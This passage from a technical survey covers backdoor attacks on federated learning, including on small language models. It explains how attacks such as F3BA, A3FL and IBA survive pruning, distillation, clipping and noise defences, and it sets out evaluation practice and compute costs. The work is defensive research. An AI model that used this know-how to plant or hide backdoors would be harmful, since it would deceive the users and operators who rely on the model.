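3. It refines the copy with exactly the settings it plans to use on the real model.
4. It measures attack success and clean accuracy again, then discards the copy.

A low final attack success rate shows that the procedure can remove the tested backdoor from this network, but the attacker's backdoor may survive. In the pruning tests, changing only the target digit or the number of pixels in the trigger changed the result from complete success to complete failure.

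Several planted backdoors give better evidence, but not as much as one might expect. If refinement removes all ten out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

at 95% confidence. Even this limit holds only if the real attack resembles the planted ones.

In BackdoorIndicator, a defence that Dao and colleagues included in their benchmark, the server plants an extra task in the global model during training, using images unlike the clients' data. It then tests the returned models on that task to decide which contain a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 67% and 100% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, but only 11–14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten selected per round, that share would be about 15% if the server simply flagged every update in the rounds with an attacker. In rounds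 without attackers, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of honest updates. A planted task can therefore flag models after almost any training, so an operator should first check how it behaves when nobody attacks.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a well-known search method, tries every class $c$ in turn. It looks for a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives their new values, by minimising

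$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

over a set $X$ of clean images. The first term is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered images to class $c$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the altered area small. If nine classes each need about 60 altered pixels and the tenth needs only nine, the tenth is probably an attacker's target.

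A server can run this search before refinement and then measure how often the refined model still responds to the patterns found. These patterns substitute for the unknown trigger, but may do so poorly. The search relies on the trigger being small, so it suits a patch of pixels better than a faint pattern across the whole image or a natural feature such as a car's colour. It also needs enough classes for one to stand out, which rules out most two-class tasks.

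In *SoK*, a systematic review of how researchers test backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on poisoned models. The detectors found backdoors from BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, in several kinds of network. They missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, which leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled.

A search can also raise false alarms, because models without a backdoor have weaknesses too. Dao and colleagues found that triggers optimised against a CIFAR-10 model succeeded up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. A pattern that works on the refined model therefore doesn't prove that a backdoor remains. The server can test the pattern on a trusted, comparable model, if it has one. If, for example, the pattern works 62% of the time on the refined model and 60% on the trusted one,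 refinement has probably removed nearly everything the attacker planted, although users are still exposed to the pattern.

### Three attacks against four defences

Because neither test reproduces the real attack, an operator also has to rely on published tests against attacks designed to survive refinement. In 2023, Fang and Chen tested FedDF, FedRAD, pruning with client rankings, and CRFL against such attacks. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with moderately uneven data ($\alpha = 1$). The server selected clients at random, so the number of attackers varied from round to round. They used a small network with two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The triggers covered 3×3 and 4×4 pixels.

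Each attack has a different property that helps it survive:

- DBA splits the trigger among the malicious clients, so no single update contains the whole backdoor.
- Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so later training doesn't overwrite it.
- F3BA, which Fang and Chen developed, alters a small share of the weights that the ordinary task needs least and fits the trigger to the model. It doesn't have to multiply its update, and honest training hardly disturbs the altered weights.

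Refinement reduced accuracy even when nobody attacked:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.70% | 37.80% |
| FedDF | 70.03% | 37.03% |
| FedRAD | 68.55% | 35.89% |
| Pruning | 63.28% | 32.06% |

On CIFAR-10, F3BA, DBA and Neurotoxin all succeeded against FedDF, FedRAD and pruning. On Tiny-ImageNet only F3BA did, while attack success for DBA and Neurotoxin soon fell as training continued. This drop is weak evidence that refinement stopped them, because Fang and Chen report in the appendix that DBA also failed on Tiny-ImageNet against plain FedAvg, so honest clients' updates were enough to erase it.

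F3BA's success against FedDF is unsurprising if the student starts from a backdoored average. The appendix says the server computes the FedAvg model before distilling, although the formula in the main text starts from the previous global model. Either way, distilling on clean reference images is unlikely to change weights that ordinary images barely use. In 2025 tests of RKD, distillation without RKD's filters also largely failed when 60% of clients ran F3BA.

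The pruning result is harder to interpret. In these tests the server used the clients' rankings during training rather than once at the end, and zeroed extreme weights every few rounds, which caused sudden losses of accuracy. As written, the procedure also gives the least active channel the lowest rank and then deletes channels with high average ranks, which would remove the most active channels. If the code does the same, the experiment is poor evidence about pruning dormant neurons.

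F3BA succeeded almost 100% of the time against CRFL with a noise level of 0.001, while DBA and Neurotoxin failed on Tiny-ImageNet. More noise stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain FedAvg. Fang and Chen still recommend CRFL, or the robust averaging rule Bulyan, to operators who can accept lower accuracy.

They also used CRFL to find out which parts of F3BA matter. These are the attack success rates after 50 rounds:

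| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training on triggered images only | 87.0% | 50.8% |
| With altered weights | 88.9% | 71.4% |
| With altered weights and a fitted trigger | 99.0% | 98.8% |

Fitting the trigger made the larger difference on both datasets, but a fitted trigger doesn't succeed by itself. When two of the 20 clients were malicious and Bulyan protected the model, F3BA succeeded only about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which is about chance for ten classes. The high success rates therefore reflect a planted backdoor. Because they come from the attack's own developers and from models with low accuracy, they are better evidence that these defences can fail than of how often they do.

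### Attacks that anticipate pruning

The 2018 Fine-Pruning paper already considered an attacker who knows the defender will prune and so makes the backdoor use neurons that clean images also activate. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning partly to counter this attack, because training on clean images changes these shared neurons.

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts the backdoor in redundant neurons, whose parameters barely change during training. Updates from honest clients therefore seldom overwrite it, and performance on the ordinary task hardly suffers. Using about 10% of the neurons, a single malicious client achieved over 90% attack success in eye disease detection and face recognition.

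This made the backdoor easier to prune. Attack success fell sharply once the defender had removed more than 40% of the neurons, and faster than for a backdoor spread over the whole model. But accuracy on the ordinary task also dropped noticeably. Shi and colleagues explain that the defender measured activations on one client's data, so neurons that looked dormant there could matter to other clients. Fine-tuning on the same data reduced accuracy so much that they left it out of the results. The test shows the danger of pruning with unrepresentative data, but it doesn't cover the version designed to avoid this problem, in which all clients report their activations.

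An attacker therefore needs different neurons to survive pruning than to survive later training. Dormant neurons are safe from honest updates but are pruned first, while shared neurons are pruned late but honest clients keep changing them. F3BA may partly avoid this tradeoff because it changes individual weights in every layer, whereas pruning deletes whole channels in one layer. An operator who tests pruning should include all three kinds of attack.

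Differential privacy noise also failed to stop the attack without a large loss of accuracy. The server clipped each update to the median length $S$ and added noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to the sum. Clipping blocks an attack that relies on a single scaled-up update, so the attacker took part repeatedly. Ten rounds after the attack, noise with $\sigma$ below 0.01 had reduced attack success by only 1–4%. At $\sigma = 0.1$, attack success was low, but accuracy had fallen by nearly 45%.

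Because one client can change the sum by at most $S$, $\sigma$ here equals the noise multiplier. The noise that ruined the model was still only a tenth of what useful privacy usually requires. The federations were small, and Shi and colleagues say their attack may not work well with millions of clients.

### Triggers that follow the model

The A3FL and IBA attacks keep fitting the trigger to the current global model. A3FL adjusts a small patch, while IBA trains a second network to generate the trigger. The fitted trigger resembles features that the model already associates with the target class. This helps the attack survive refinement, which is supposed to preserve those features.

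Dao and colleagues tested both in *BackFed*, under conditions meant to be more realistic than those of many earlier tests. The CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of them malicious, and the server selected ten at random in each round. The procedure had four stages:

1. All clients trained ResNet-18 honestly for 2,000 rounds, which gave an accuracy of 74.0%.
2. Training continued for 300 rounds with the defence switched on and no attack, so that the model could adapt to the defence.
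3. The attack ran for 300 rounds. Each malicious client put triggers on 20 of every 64 training images whenever the server selected it.
4. Honest training continued for another 300 rounds.

They report three measures. Average attack success covers the last 30 rounds of the attack, and peak attack success is the highest in any round. Lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack stops in which attack success stays above 50%. The results for plain averaging and for clipping the clients' updates were:

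| Attack | FedAvg: average / peak / lifespan | Clipping: average / peak / lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% / 70.5% / 263 | 48.9% / 59.4% / 127 |
| DBA | 37.8% / 46.1% / 0 | 9.5% / 21.6% / 0 |
| Rare images as triggers | 46.6% / 50.5% / 0 | 46.8% / 51.5% / 0 |
| A3FL | 96.9% / 98.2% / 299 | 90.0% / 95.5% / 299 |
| IBA | 100% / 100% / 299 | 100% / 100% / 299 |

Clipping greatly weakened only DBA. It had little effect on A3FL and none on IBA, and both lasted for nearly the whole period after the attack. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, clipping did not reduce average attack success for any of the four attacks that worked without a defence.

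When the malicious clients instead attacked in a single round with multiplied updates (model replacement), clipping reduced attack success with a fixed trigger from 99.4% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting. An operator who tested clipping only against this attack would conclude that it works almost perfectly, even though it barely slows an attacker who sends normal-sized updates in many rounds.

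A backdoor can have a lifespan of zero and still work, since an attack that succeeds 46% of the time never crosses the 50% threshold. Lifespan also depends on the server's learning rate. A low rate made the backdoor spread more slowly but last longer, while a high rate let honest updates erase it sooner.

FLAME, which adds filtering and noise to clipping, did worse against the fixed trigger than no defence, with an average attack success of 84.2%. Only 4.1% of the updates it rejected came from malicious clients, compared with roughly 15% if it had rejected updates at random. It therefore increased the attackers' share of the average.

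*BackFed* describes weak noise but reports no results for it, and it doesn't test distillation or pruning. Its results are evidence about clipping and FLAME, and about how strong an attack a refinement method should be tested against.

### Errors in published tests

Dao and colleagues also examined the code and assumptions behind earlier attacks. They found several errors that make attacks look stronger than they are:

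- Most attack code adds the trigger after normalising the image. A real attacker has to add it to the original image, before the model's software processes it.
- The official code for A3FL allowed pixel values outside the possible range. Correcting this made the attack much less effective.
- The Neurotoxin tests used the same data to train the backdoor and to measure it, so the model could have memorised the test images.
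- The code for 3DFed, another attack, contained a mistake in the defence it was competing against, which made that defence worse at finding malicious updates.

Unrealistic assumptions can have the same effect. The original DBA tests had all the attackers take part in the same rounds, so the pieces of the trigger arrived together. When clients were selected at random, DBA did worse than a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels, contrary to the original finding. Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients trained on a shared dataset. If they didn't, they tended to place the backdoor in different parameters, some of which honest clients also used.

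A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Several results for pruning, FLAME and RKD include DBA, and a low attack success rate against DBA is weaker evidence for the defence if the attack would have done poorly without it. The undefended attack success rate should therefore come from the same network, data and selection rule as the defended one.

### How much knowing the trigger helps

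A researcher can also give the defence access to information that a real server wouldn't have. In the unrefereed preprint *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) measured the effect of one such advantage. They trained models to recognise attacks in tables of network-traffic data, using ten clients, up to two of them malicious in the main tests. The backdoor made the models classify harmful traffic as benign.

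RepGuard compares each client's model with one trained on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to similar models. Without access to the trigger, it left average attack success at 0.49. When it could test every client's model with the attacker's exact trigger, attack success fell to 0.12, while performance on the ordinary task stayed about the same. RepGuard's developers conclude that knowing the trigger does more to suppress the backdoor than comparing models.

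The preprint also attributes earlier near-zero results for similar defences to knowledge of the trigger, but an experiment on RepGuard can't establish that. RepGuard also decides how to combine clients and isn't mainly a refinement method. The warning still applies to refinement, because a researcher who uses measured attack success to choose a setting gives the defence information about the trigger. The main tests of Neural Attention Distillation, for example, used a weight chosen separately for each attack.

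Tusar and Sazid also varied the trigger's strength. At a magnitude of 0.5, attack success was 0.10 with RepGuard and 0.40 without a defence. At 2 and above, it was close to 1.0 with or without RepGuard. Testing only weak or only strong triggers would have given a misleading picture of the defence.

In a separate experiment, the clients trained with differential privacy for single examples. Attack success was 0.90 at $\varepsilon = 16.5$ and still 0.73 at $\varepsilon = 0.32$, a much stricter setting. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, fell only from 0.654 to 0.623. The attack's persistence is not surprising, because this form of privacy limits the influence of one record and a malicious client controls many. The experiment doesn't show what noise added by the server would do.

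These experiments used one type of small network, one family of triggers and, in the two main settings, only three or five rounds of training, so they are better evidence about how to run a test than about how a large image model would behave.

### What a fair test needs

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them for models trained in one place. About 73% of the defences had faced tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes. Together with the federated studies, the review suggests these requirements for a test of refinement:

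1. Keep the test trigger away from whoever chooses the settings. They can use clean accuracy and other planted backdoors.
2. Try the same triggered inputs on the backdoored model, the refined model and a model trained without attackers. The third gives the floor for attack success.
3. Include faint and strong triggers, natural features, and triggers fitted to the model.
4. Include an attacker who knows the refinement method, and check that the attack works when the defence is off.
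5. Select malicious clients by the same rule as honest ones, and give them separate data unless the test is about attackers who share data.
6. Add triggers to the original inputs, and keep test data separate from both the clients' data and the server's reference data.
7. Repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.
8. Refine a clean model too, and report how much accuracy it loses and how long the procedure takes.
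9. Continue federated training after the attack stops, to see whether the backdoor fades or returns.

Repeating an experiment matters more when measuring attack success than when measuring accuracy. When Abad and colleagues ran one experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. In Tusar and Sazid's tests on one dataset, a version of RepGuard appeared significantly better than a competing method after three runs, but the difference was no longer significant after six.

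A model can also have a low attack success rate because it has learned too little. On one of the traffic datasets, the undefended model's rate was only 0.33, while the defended models' rates were close to 1.0. Tusar and Sazid attribute the lower figure to a poor classifier.

Results on small images may not carry over to harder tasks. Abad and colleagues tested every defence with its default settings and found that Neural Attention Distillation was among the better ones on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Careful tuning might have helped, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tune against it, so default settings are a reasonable comparison.

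### Evidence on language models

Most detailed evidence about refinement comes from image classifiers. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to attack two small language models, but with no defence in place. An LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the next word in Reddit comments, and ALBERT, a compact transformer, classified tweets as positive or negative. The attackers controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned all of those clients' training examples for 200 rounds.

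Attack success stayed above 95% on both models, including during 200 further rounds of honest training, so waiting for that training to erase the backdoors would not have worked. They lasted longer than most image backdoors. ALBERT lost more than three points of accuracy when the attack began, then gradually recovered. The experiments don't show whether refinement would remove these backdoors.

The tests of noise, FLAME and unlearning on text had mixed results. They used fairly small models, and none used a large model that writes long answers.

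In the Reddit experiment, the attack succeeded if the model predicted one chosen word after a fixed phrase, which a program can check exactly. Testing a model that writes whole paragraphs would require a different measure of success, because a backdoor might change the model's advice or opinion, and the change could appear in many wordings. The tester would need a rule for deciding which answers count as the attacker's, and would have to apply the same rule to a clean model to measure how often such answers appear without a backdoor.

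## What refinement costs and how often to apply it

Few papers on backdoor defences report running times, so an operator choosing a refinement method usually has to estimate how much computation it needs from the steps it involves. That estimate leaves out other drawbacks, such as lost accuracy, which often limit how frequently a server can refine the model.

### Cost formulas

A forward pass, in which a network processes one example and produces its outputs, is a convenient unit of computation. Training on one example takes about as much computation as three forward passes. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. The backward step then calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on its weights, and each of these two calculations takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass.

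In the formulas below, $F$ is the number of multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) in one forward pass. Each of the $K$ clients has $n$ images and trains on them for $e$ epochs (passes over the data) in every round. The server has $M$ reference images and trains the student on them for $E$ epochs.

| Method | Approximate computation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary client training, for comparison | $3KneF$ per round |
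| Distilling the client models into one | $(K+3)EMF$, or $(K+3E)MF$ if the server saves the teachers' outputs |
| Distilling the global model into a student | $4EMF$, plus any retraining of the teacher |
| Pruning with client reports | $KnF$ for the clients' activations, $PVF$ to test $P$ pruning levels on $V$ validation images, and about ten rounds of client training |
| Clipping and noise | $2Kd$ multiplications and $d$ random draws, for a model with $d$ parameters |
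| CRFL's voting | $cF$ for every prediction, with $c$ noisy copies |

The value of $F$ depends on the network and image size. A convolution with 3×3 filters, $a$ input channels, $b$ output channels and an output grid of $h \times h$ takes $9abh^2$ multiply-adds. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has four convolutions with 64 channels in and out on a 32×32 grid, which take about 38 million each, or 151 million together. Each of the three later groups of layers takes 134 million, and the rest of the network takes less than 2 million, for a total of about 0.56 billion. The original ImageNet version shrinks the image in its first layers, so it needs about a fifteenth as many multiply-adds for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing $F$ doesn't affect comparisons between methods that run the same network.

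### A worked example

Suppose ten clients each train ResNet-18 on 500 images for two epochs per round. The server trains the student for one epoch on 10,000 reference images.

| Work | Forward passes | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training by all ten clients | 30,000 | 17 trillion |
| Running ten teachers on the reference images | 100,000 | 56 trillion |
| Training the student | 30,000 | 17 trillion |
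| Distillation in total | 130,000 | 73 trillion |
| Testing 50 pruning levels on 1,000 images | 50,000 | 28 trillion |

Even this short distillation takes more than four times as much computation as all the client training in the round. Most of that computation comes from running the teachers, so it grows with the number of clients. With 100 clients of the same size, the server would need about 577 trillion multiply-adds.

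The clients also train in parallel, and the server starts distilling only after they finish. Each client's training takes 3,000 passes, so the server has to be about 43 times as fast as a client to finish distilling in the same time. That may be realistic if the clients are phones and the server has several graphics processors, but not if the clients are hospitals with hardware similar to the server's. The server can shorten the wait by running the teachers on separate processors.

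### Distillation with FedDF's own settings

FedDF allows far more than one epoch. Lin and colleagues point out that the compute required depends on the number of steps and the batch size, not on the size of the reference dataset. Their limit of 10,000 steps with 128 images per step comes to 1.28 million images. With ten teachers, that takes 16.6 million passes, or about 9,300 trillion multiply-adds, 555 times the compute used for client training in the example. Training stops early only after 1,000 steps without improvement, so even the shortest run takes about 55 times as much compute as the client training. Stopping after 100 steps, which came close to the best accuracy in one of their tests, would take about 5.5 times as much.

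The server can avoid much of this computation by running each teacher once on each reference image and storing the averaged logits, which take up only 0.4 MB for 10,000 images and ten classes. The longest run then requires about 2,200 trillion multiply-adds instead of 9,300 trillion. This doesn't work if the server crops the images differently each time or uses a generator that never repeats an image.

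Validation can also require a lot of computation. The server in the CIFAR-10 tests held back 5,000 images to decide when to stop, so each check takes 5,000 forward passes, compared with 1,408 for a distillation step with eight teachers. Checking after every step would more than quadruple the total computation, while checking every 100 steps would add less than 4%.

FedDF needs fewer rounds, which partly offsets this work. The next table applies the formulas to Lin and colleagues' results for reaching 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with eight of 20 clients in each round and moderately uneven data ($\alpha = 1$). Each client held about 2,250 images. The server figure is the maximum the step limit allows.

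| Method | Rounds | Passes by clients | Passes by the server | Models sent in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, 1 local epoch | 246 | 13 million | none | 3,936 |
| FedAvg, 40 local epochs | 104 | 225 million | none | 1,664 |
| FedDF, 40 local epochs | 20 | 43 million | up to 282 million | 320 |

Compared with FedAvg at 40 local epochs, FedDF cut the clients' computation by about four-fifths, but total computation rose by at most 45%. FedAvg with one local epoch needed far less computation than either, but many more rounds. FedDF is therefore attractive when communication is slow or expensive and the server has computing power to spare. These runs had no attackers, so they don't show whether a defence built on FedDF would save as many rounds.

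If clients use different network architectures, the server needs a student for each one. *Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) describes how FedDF does this, with every client model teaching every student. The students can share the teachers' outputs, so ten teachers and three architectures of similar size require 19 passes per image instead of 39 for three separate distillations.

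FedRAD's median scores add little computation to distillation, because the server can use the same teacher outputs for the scores and for the student's targets. The server has to keep each teacher's logits until it has calculated the medians, which takes about 12 MB for 30 clients, 10,000 images and ten classes.

A server that distills only the finished global model has one teacher instead of ten. If it uses Neural Attention Distillation with 2,500 images and trains the teacher and then the student for ten epochs each, it needs 175,000 passes, or 98 trillion multiply-adds. That is close to the computation for one short distillation of ten client models, but the server does it only once.

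### Where pruning spends its time

In the example, the clients need only 5,000 passes, or 2.8 trillion multiply-adds, to measure activations. Testing 50 pruning levels takes the server another 28 trillion, but most of this is unnecessary because pruning the last convolutional layer doesn't change any earlier layer. The server can run the validation images through the network once and save that layer's outputs, along with the values that bypass it through ResNet's shortcut connection. These take up about 66 MB for 1,000 images. To test a pruning level, the server sets the deleted channels to zero and repeats only the final steps. All 50 tests together need fewer multiplications than one forward pass of a single image.

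Saving outputs helps less when the server zeroes extreme weights, because the server then has to recalculate the layer itself, which would take about 0.75 trillion multiply-adds for 20 thresholds. Saving outputs doesn't help at all with methods such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which can change the first layer.

Fine-tuning takes much more computation than choosing the channels. Ten rounds of client training take 168 trillion multiply-adds, so the whole procedure takes about as much computation as 12 ordinary rounds, even without saved outputs. Running it once adds 0.6% to the computation for 2,000 rounds of training. Repeating it in every round would multiply the total by about 13, and the clients would do about 86% of the extra work.

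Fine-tuning also requires far more communication than pruning. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, which take up 45 MB as 32-bit numbers. Fine-tuning it for ten rounds with ten clients means sending about 9 GB. For pruning, a client's ranking of the 512 channels in the last layer takes about 1 KB, and a vote takes 64 bytes.

Ranking neurons takes one exchange with the clients, or two if they also have to test the pruned models, according to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. A client that tested 50 pruning levels on 500 images without saving any outputs would do about as much work as in eight rounds of training. More clients can take part in these exchanges than in a training round, so the server can collect reports from clients it rarely selects for training.

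### Noise is cheap until prediction

Clipping takes about two multiplications per parameter for each client, one to measure the update's length and one to scale it. For ten clients and ResNet-18, that comes to 224 million multiplications, less than half as many as one forward pass. Adding noise takes 11.2 million random draws, regardless of the noise strength. Both steps take negligible computation compared with distillation.

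FLAME also compares every pair of client models, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten clients takes about 0.5 billion multiply-adds, while comparing all 499,500 pairs among a thousand clients takes about 5.6 trillion, which is still less than a tenth of the computation for the short distillation with ten teachers.

CRFL also adds little computation during training, but its voting makes every prediction take more. With 1,000 noisy copies of ResNet-18, one prediction would take 0.56 trillion multiply-adds. After 60,000 predictions, voting would have used as much computation as client training over the example's 2,000 rounds. CRFL's proof doesn't cover networks like ResNet-18, so the operator wouldn't get a certificate in return for this extra computation. For the single-layer model with 7,850 parameters used on MNIST, 1,000 copies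 take about 8 million multiply-adds per prediction, which most devices can handle easily.

### Measured times

Alharbi and colleagues published the most direct timing comparison of distillation methods. In their table, RLR is a simple rule that adjusts the learning rate to limit suspicious updates.

| Method | Defence time |
|---|---|
| RLR | 0.02 seconds |
| FLAME | 37.1 seconds |
| RKD | 42.0 seconds |
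| FedDF | 141.7 seconds |
| FedBE | 198.8 seconds |

They don't state the hardware, the dataset or whether these times cover one round or a whole run, so the times are useful only for comparing the methods, and even that comparison is uncertain. They attribute RKD's speed to clustering single similarity scores instead of whole models, but FedDF does no clustering, so this can't explain why RKD was more than three times as fast as FedDF.

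A better explanation may be that RKD, as written, calculates the teachers' logits once before training the student, while FedDF runs the teachers again on every batch. With 30 teachers and five epochs, this alone would make RKD about 3.7 times as fast. RKD also uses fewer teachers when its filters reject some clients. If saving the logits accounts for most of the difference, an operator can speed up FedDF the same way without adding a filter.

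FLAME's time of 37 seconds is also hard to explain by its arithmetic. Comparing 30 ResNet-18 models takes about as many multiplications as nine forward passes, which a modern processor should finish far faster. The code may be slow, or the measurement may include other work or several rounds. Sturluson and colleagues give no running times for FedRAD.

Tusar and Sazid timed the server's work separately from the clients' training. RepGuard and its two variants took between 7.7 and 9.8 seconds of server time per run for scoring, fine-tuning and distillation, compared with about 230 seconds for client training. The total times are too noisy to show how much time the defence adds. The total was 258 seconds with plain averaging and 329 seconds with RepGuard, a difference far larger than the 9.8 seconds of measured server work. A variant of RepGuard finished in 237 seconds, faster than plain averaging.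 Tusar and Sazid say CPU noise affected the total times, but they don't name the processor.

The separate measurement is more useful, but it may leave out the time spent training on trusted data. Tusar and Sazid list an overhead of about zero for FLTrust, a competing method that also does this training, so they may not have counted it for RepGuard either. They used ten clients and a small network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which needs tens of thousands of multiply-adds per example. ResNet-18 needs more than 10,000 times as many. The overhead was about 4% for this network but could differ for an image model, because the ratio depends on the number of reference examples and local epochs.

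Filters that inspect models before averaging can take much less computation than distillation. Obioma and colleagues' filter runs each client model on only 64 examples, so ten clients require 640 forward passes, compared with 100,000 for the teachers in the worked example. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) scores each neuron from the model's parameters alone, so the server needs no examples. It avoids reconstructing triggers partly because that search has to run once for every class. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would need 100 times as many searches as a ten-class dataset. An operator who tests a refined model by searching for triggers also has to run one search per class.

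Some filters that work without data still require a lot of computation. In *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the server trains an image generator in every round. The generator learns to make images that the new global model classifies confidently but the previous one doesn't, since such images may reveal a newly learned trigger. Each training step runs one image per class forward and backward through both global models, which takes about 40 passes for ten classes. A thousand steps with ResNet-18 would take 22 trillion multiply-adds, more than the client training in the worked example. A second stage then refines the images, which requires further computation.

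### Costs that a stopwatch misses

Plain averaging needs little memory, because the server can add each client's model to a running total and then delete that model. Methods that compare or distill client models have to keep them. For ResNet-18, 30 client models take up 1.3 GB and 1,000 take up 45 GB. The server can distill with little working memory by loading one client model at a time and adding its logits to a running total, but it has to keep the models on disk until all of them have run.

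Methods that use past behaviour need more storage. FedDAB, the filter in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, records whether each parameter of each client rose or fell in each round. For one client training ResNet-18, one round of these signs takes up at least 2.8 MB. Ten rounds for 100 clients take up 2.8 GB, or 45 GB if the software stores each sign as a 32-bit number. FedDAB also adds computation to the clients' training, because a client runs each image through the current global model and its own previous model in addition to the model it is training. Unless the client saves the extra outputs, this raises the computation per image from about three passes to five, an increase of two-thirds that would not show up in measurements taken at the server.

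Refinement also requires someone to collect reference images and check them for triggers, even if the server needs no labels. An operator who could legally train on these images should count as a loss any accuracy that training on them might have added.

Refinement can also lower accuracy or slow training. In Fang and Chen's CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, repeated pruning lowered accuracy by more than eight points, while FedDF lowered it by less than two. In the worked example, if a defence makes training take 200 more rounds, the clients do another 3,400 trillion multiply-adds, the same amount of computation as 46 of the short distillations. Wan and colleagues warn that filters that always discard some clients can slow convergence even when nobody attacks. An operator should compare methods by the total time needed to reach a given accuracy, as well as by the time per round.

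Privacy can run out too. Refinement on the server's own data costs none, but every pruning report gives away some information about a client's private data. Noise chosen for privacy has to cover all the rounds together. If the same clients take part in $r$ rounds, the noise multiplier $z$ in each round gives about the same protection as a single release with a multiplier of

$$z_{\text{total}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{r}}$$

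To match the privacy of a single release with a noise multiplier of 1, each of 100 rounds needs a multiplier of 10, and each of 2,000 rounds needs about 45. Selecting clients at random reduces the required multiplier considerably when each client takes part in only a small share of the rounds. The server can't preserve privacy by adding noise only in every tenth round, because the models from the other nine rounds would have no protection.

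### Every round, every few rounds or once

Frequent refinement leaves an attacker less time, but costs more and may do lasting damage to accuracy. A simple calculation shows how losses accumulate. Suppose each refinement lowers accuracy by $\ell$ points, and honest training then recovers a share $\rho$ of the total loss before the next one. After many refinements, the loss $L$ immediately after each one settles where

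$$L = (1-\rho)L + \ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{\ell}{\rho}$$

For the next table, we assume 2,000 rounds, a loss of two points per refinement and a recovery of 10% per round. Each refinement takes one minute, during which the clients wait. One of 100 clients is malicious, and the server selects ten clients at random each round.

| Schedule | Total waiting time | Loss after the last refinement | Chance that the attacker takes part between refinements |
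|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33 hours | 20 points | 10% |
| Every ten rounds | 3.3 hours | 3.1 points | 65% |
| Once at the end | 1 minute | 2 points | almost 100% |

The accuracy loss depends heavily on the recovery rate. If honest training recovers half of the loss each round, refining every round lowers accuracy by four points instead of 20. Losses may also stop accumulating, since pruning the same channels again does no further damage and distilling several client models can improve accuracy. The formula fits noise better because each round adds fresh noise. An operator can estimate the loss from one refinement and the recovery rate by refining a model once and tracking its accuracy over the next few rounds.

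Uneven client data make it harder to decide how often to refine. In the MNIST tests of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, models took more rounds to train when each client held data for three digits than when each held data for seven, but the backdoor took fewer rounds to plant. With very uneven data, a model may therefore recover more slowly after each refinement, and an attacker may replant the backdoor in fewer rounds. Refining more often would limit the attacker, but the model would spend more rounds recovering.

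An attacker who uses model replacement needs only one round to plant a new backdoor between refinements. With ten malicious clients among 100, and ten selected per round, at least one attacker takes part in 67% of rounds. If the operator refined every ten rounds, the model would almost never stay clean until the next refinement. If phones make predictions with each new global model, their users are exposed for up to nine rounds. If the operator releases only the final model, a backdoor planted between refinements does harm only if it makes the last refinement less effective.

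Some methods don't work if the server applies them only occasionally. Yang and colleagues look for a trigger in the difference between the old and new global models, so they assume that the old one is clean. If the server skips the check in the round when the attack happens, both models may contain the backdoor in the next round, and the difference may no longer reveal it. Clipping also has to happen in every round, because a single unclipped round is enough for model replacement.

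Other methods are suited to a single use at the end of training, but only if no client can change the model afterwards. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* comes closest to testing this. In its Fashion-MNIST experiment, malicious clients rebuilt part of the backdoor during the fine-tuning after pruning. The experiment didn't compare refinement intervals, so it doesn't show how often a server should refine a model during training.

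The same work suggests a measure for the rounds in between that adds almost no computation. The researchers penalized large weights in the last convolutional layer during training. A strong enough penalty made the backdoor much harder to plant, but increasing the penalty also lowered ordinary accuracy. A malicious client that controls its own training can leave the penalty out, so a server would do better to shrink those weights itself after averaging.

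For most federations, it is reasonable to clip updates in every round and save the more demanding refinement for models that people will use. The server can refine a copy for release and continue training from the unrefined model, so accuracy losses don't accumulate and clients don't have to wait. However, any backdoor stays in the training model, where it may become harder to remove, and clients who make predictions with that model remain exposed. The operator therefore has to refine and test every release, including small updates. Distilling in every round makes more sense when it replaces averaging and saves enough rounds to justify the extra work.

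A server could also avoid the wait by sending out the averaged model immediately and refining it while the clients train. But the clients would then compute their updates from the unrefined model, and adding those updates to the refined one could bring back part of the backdoor.

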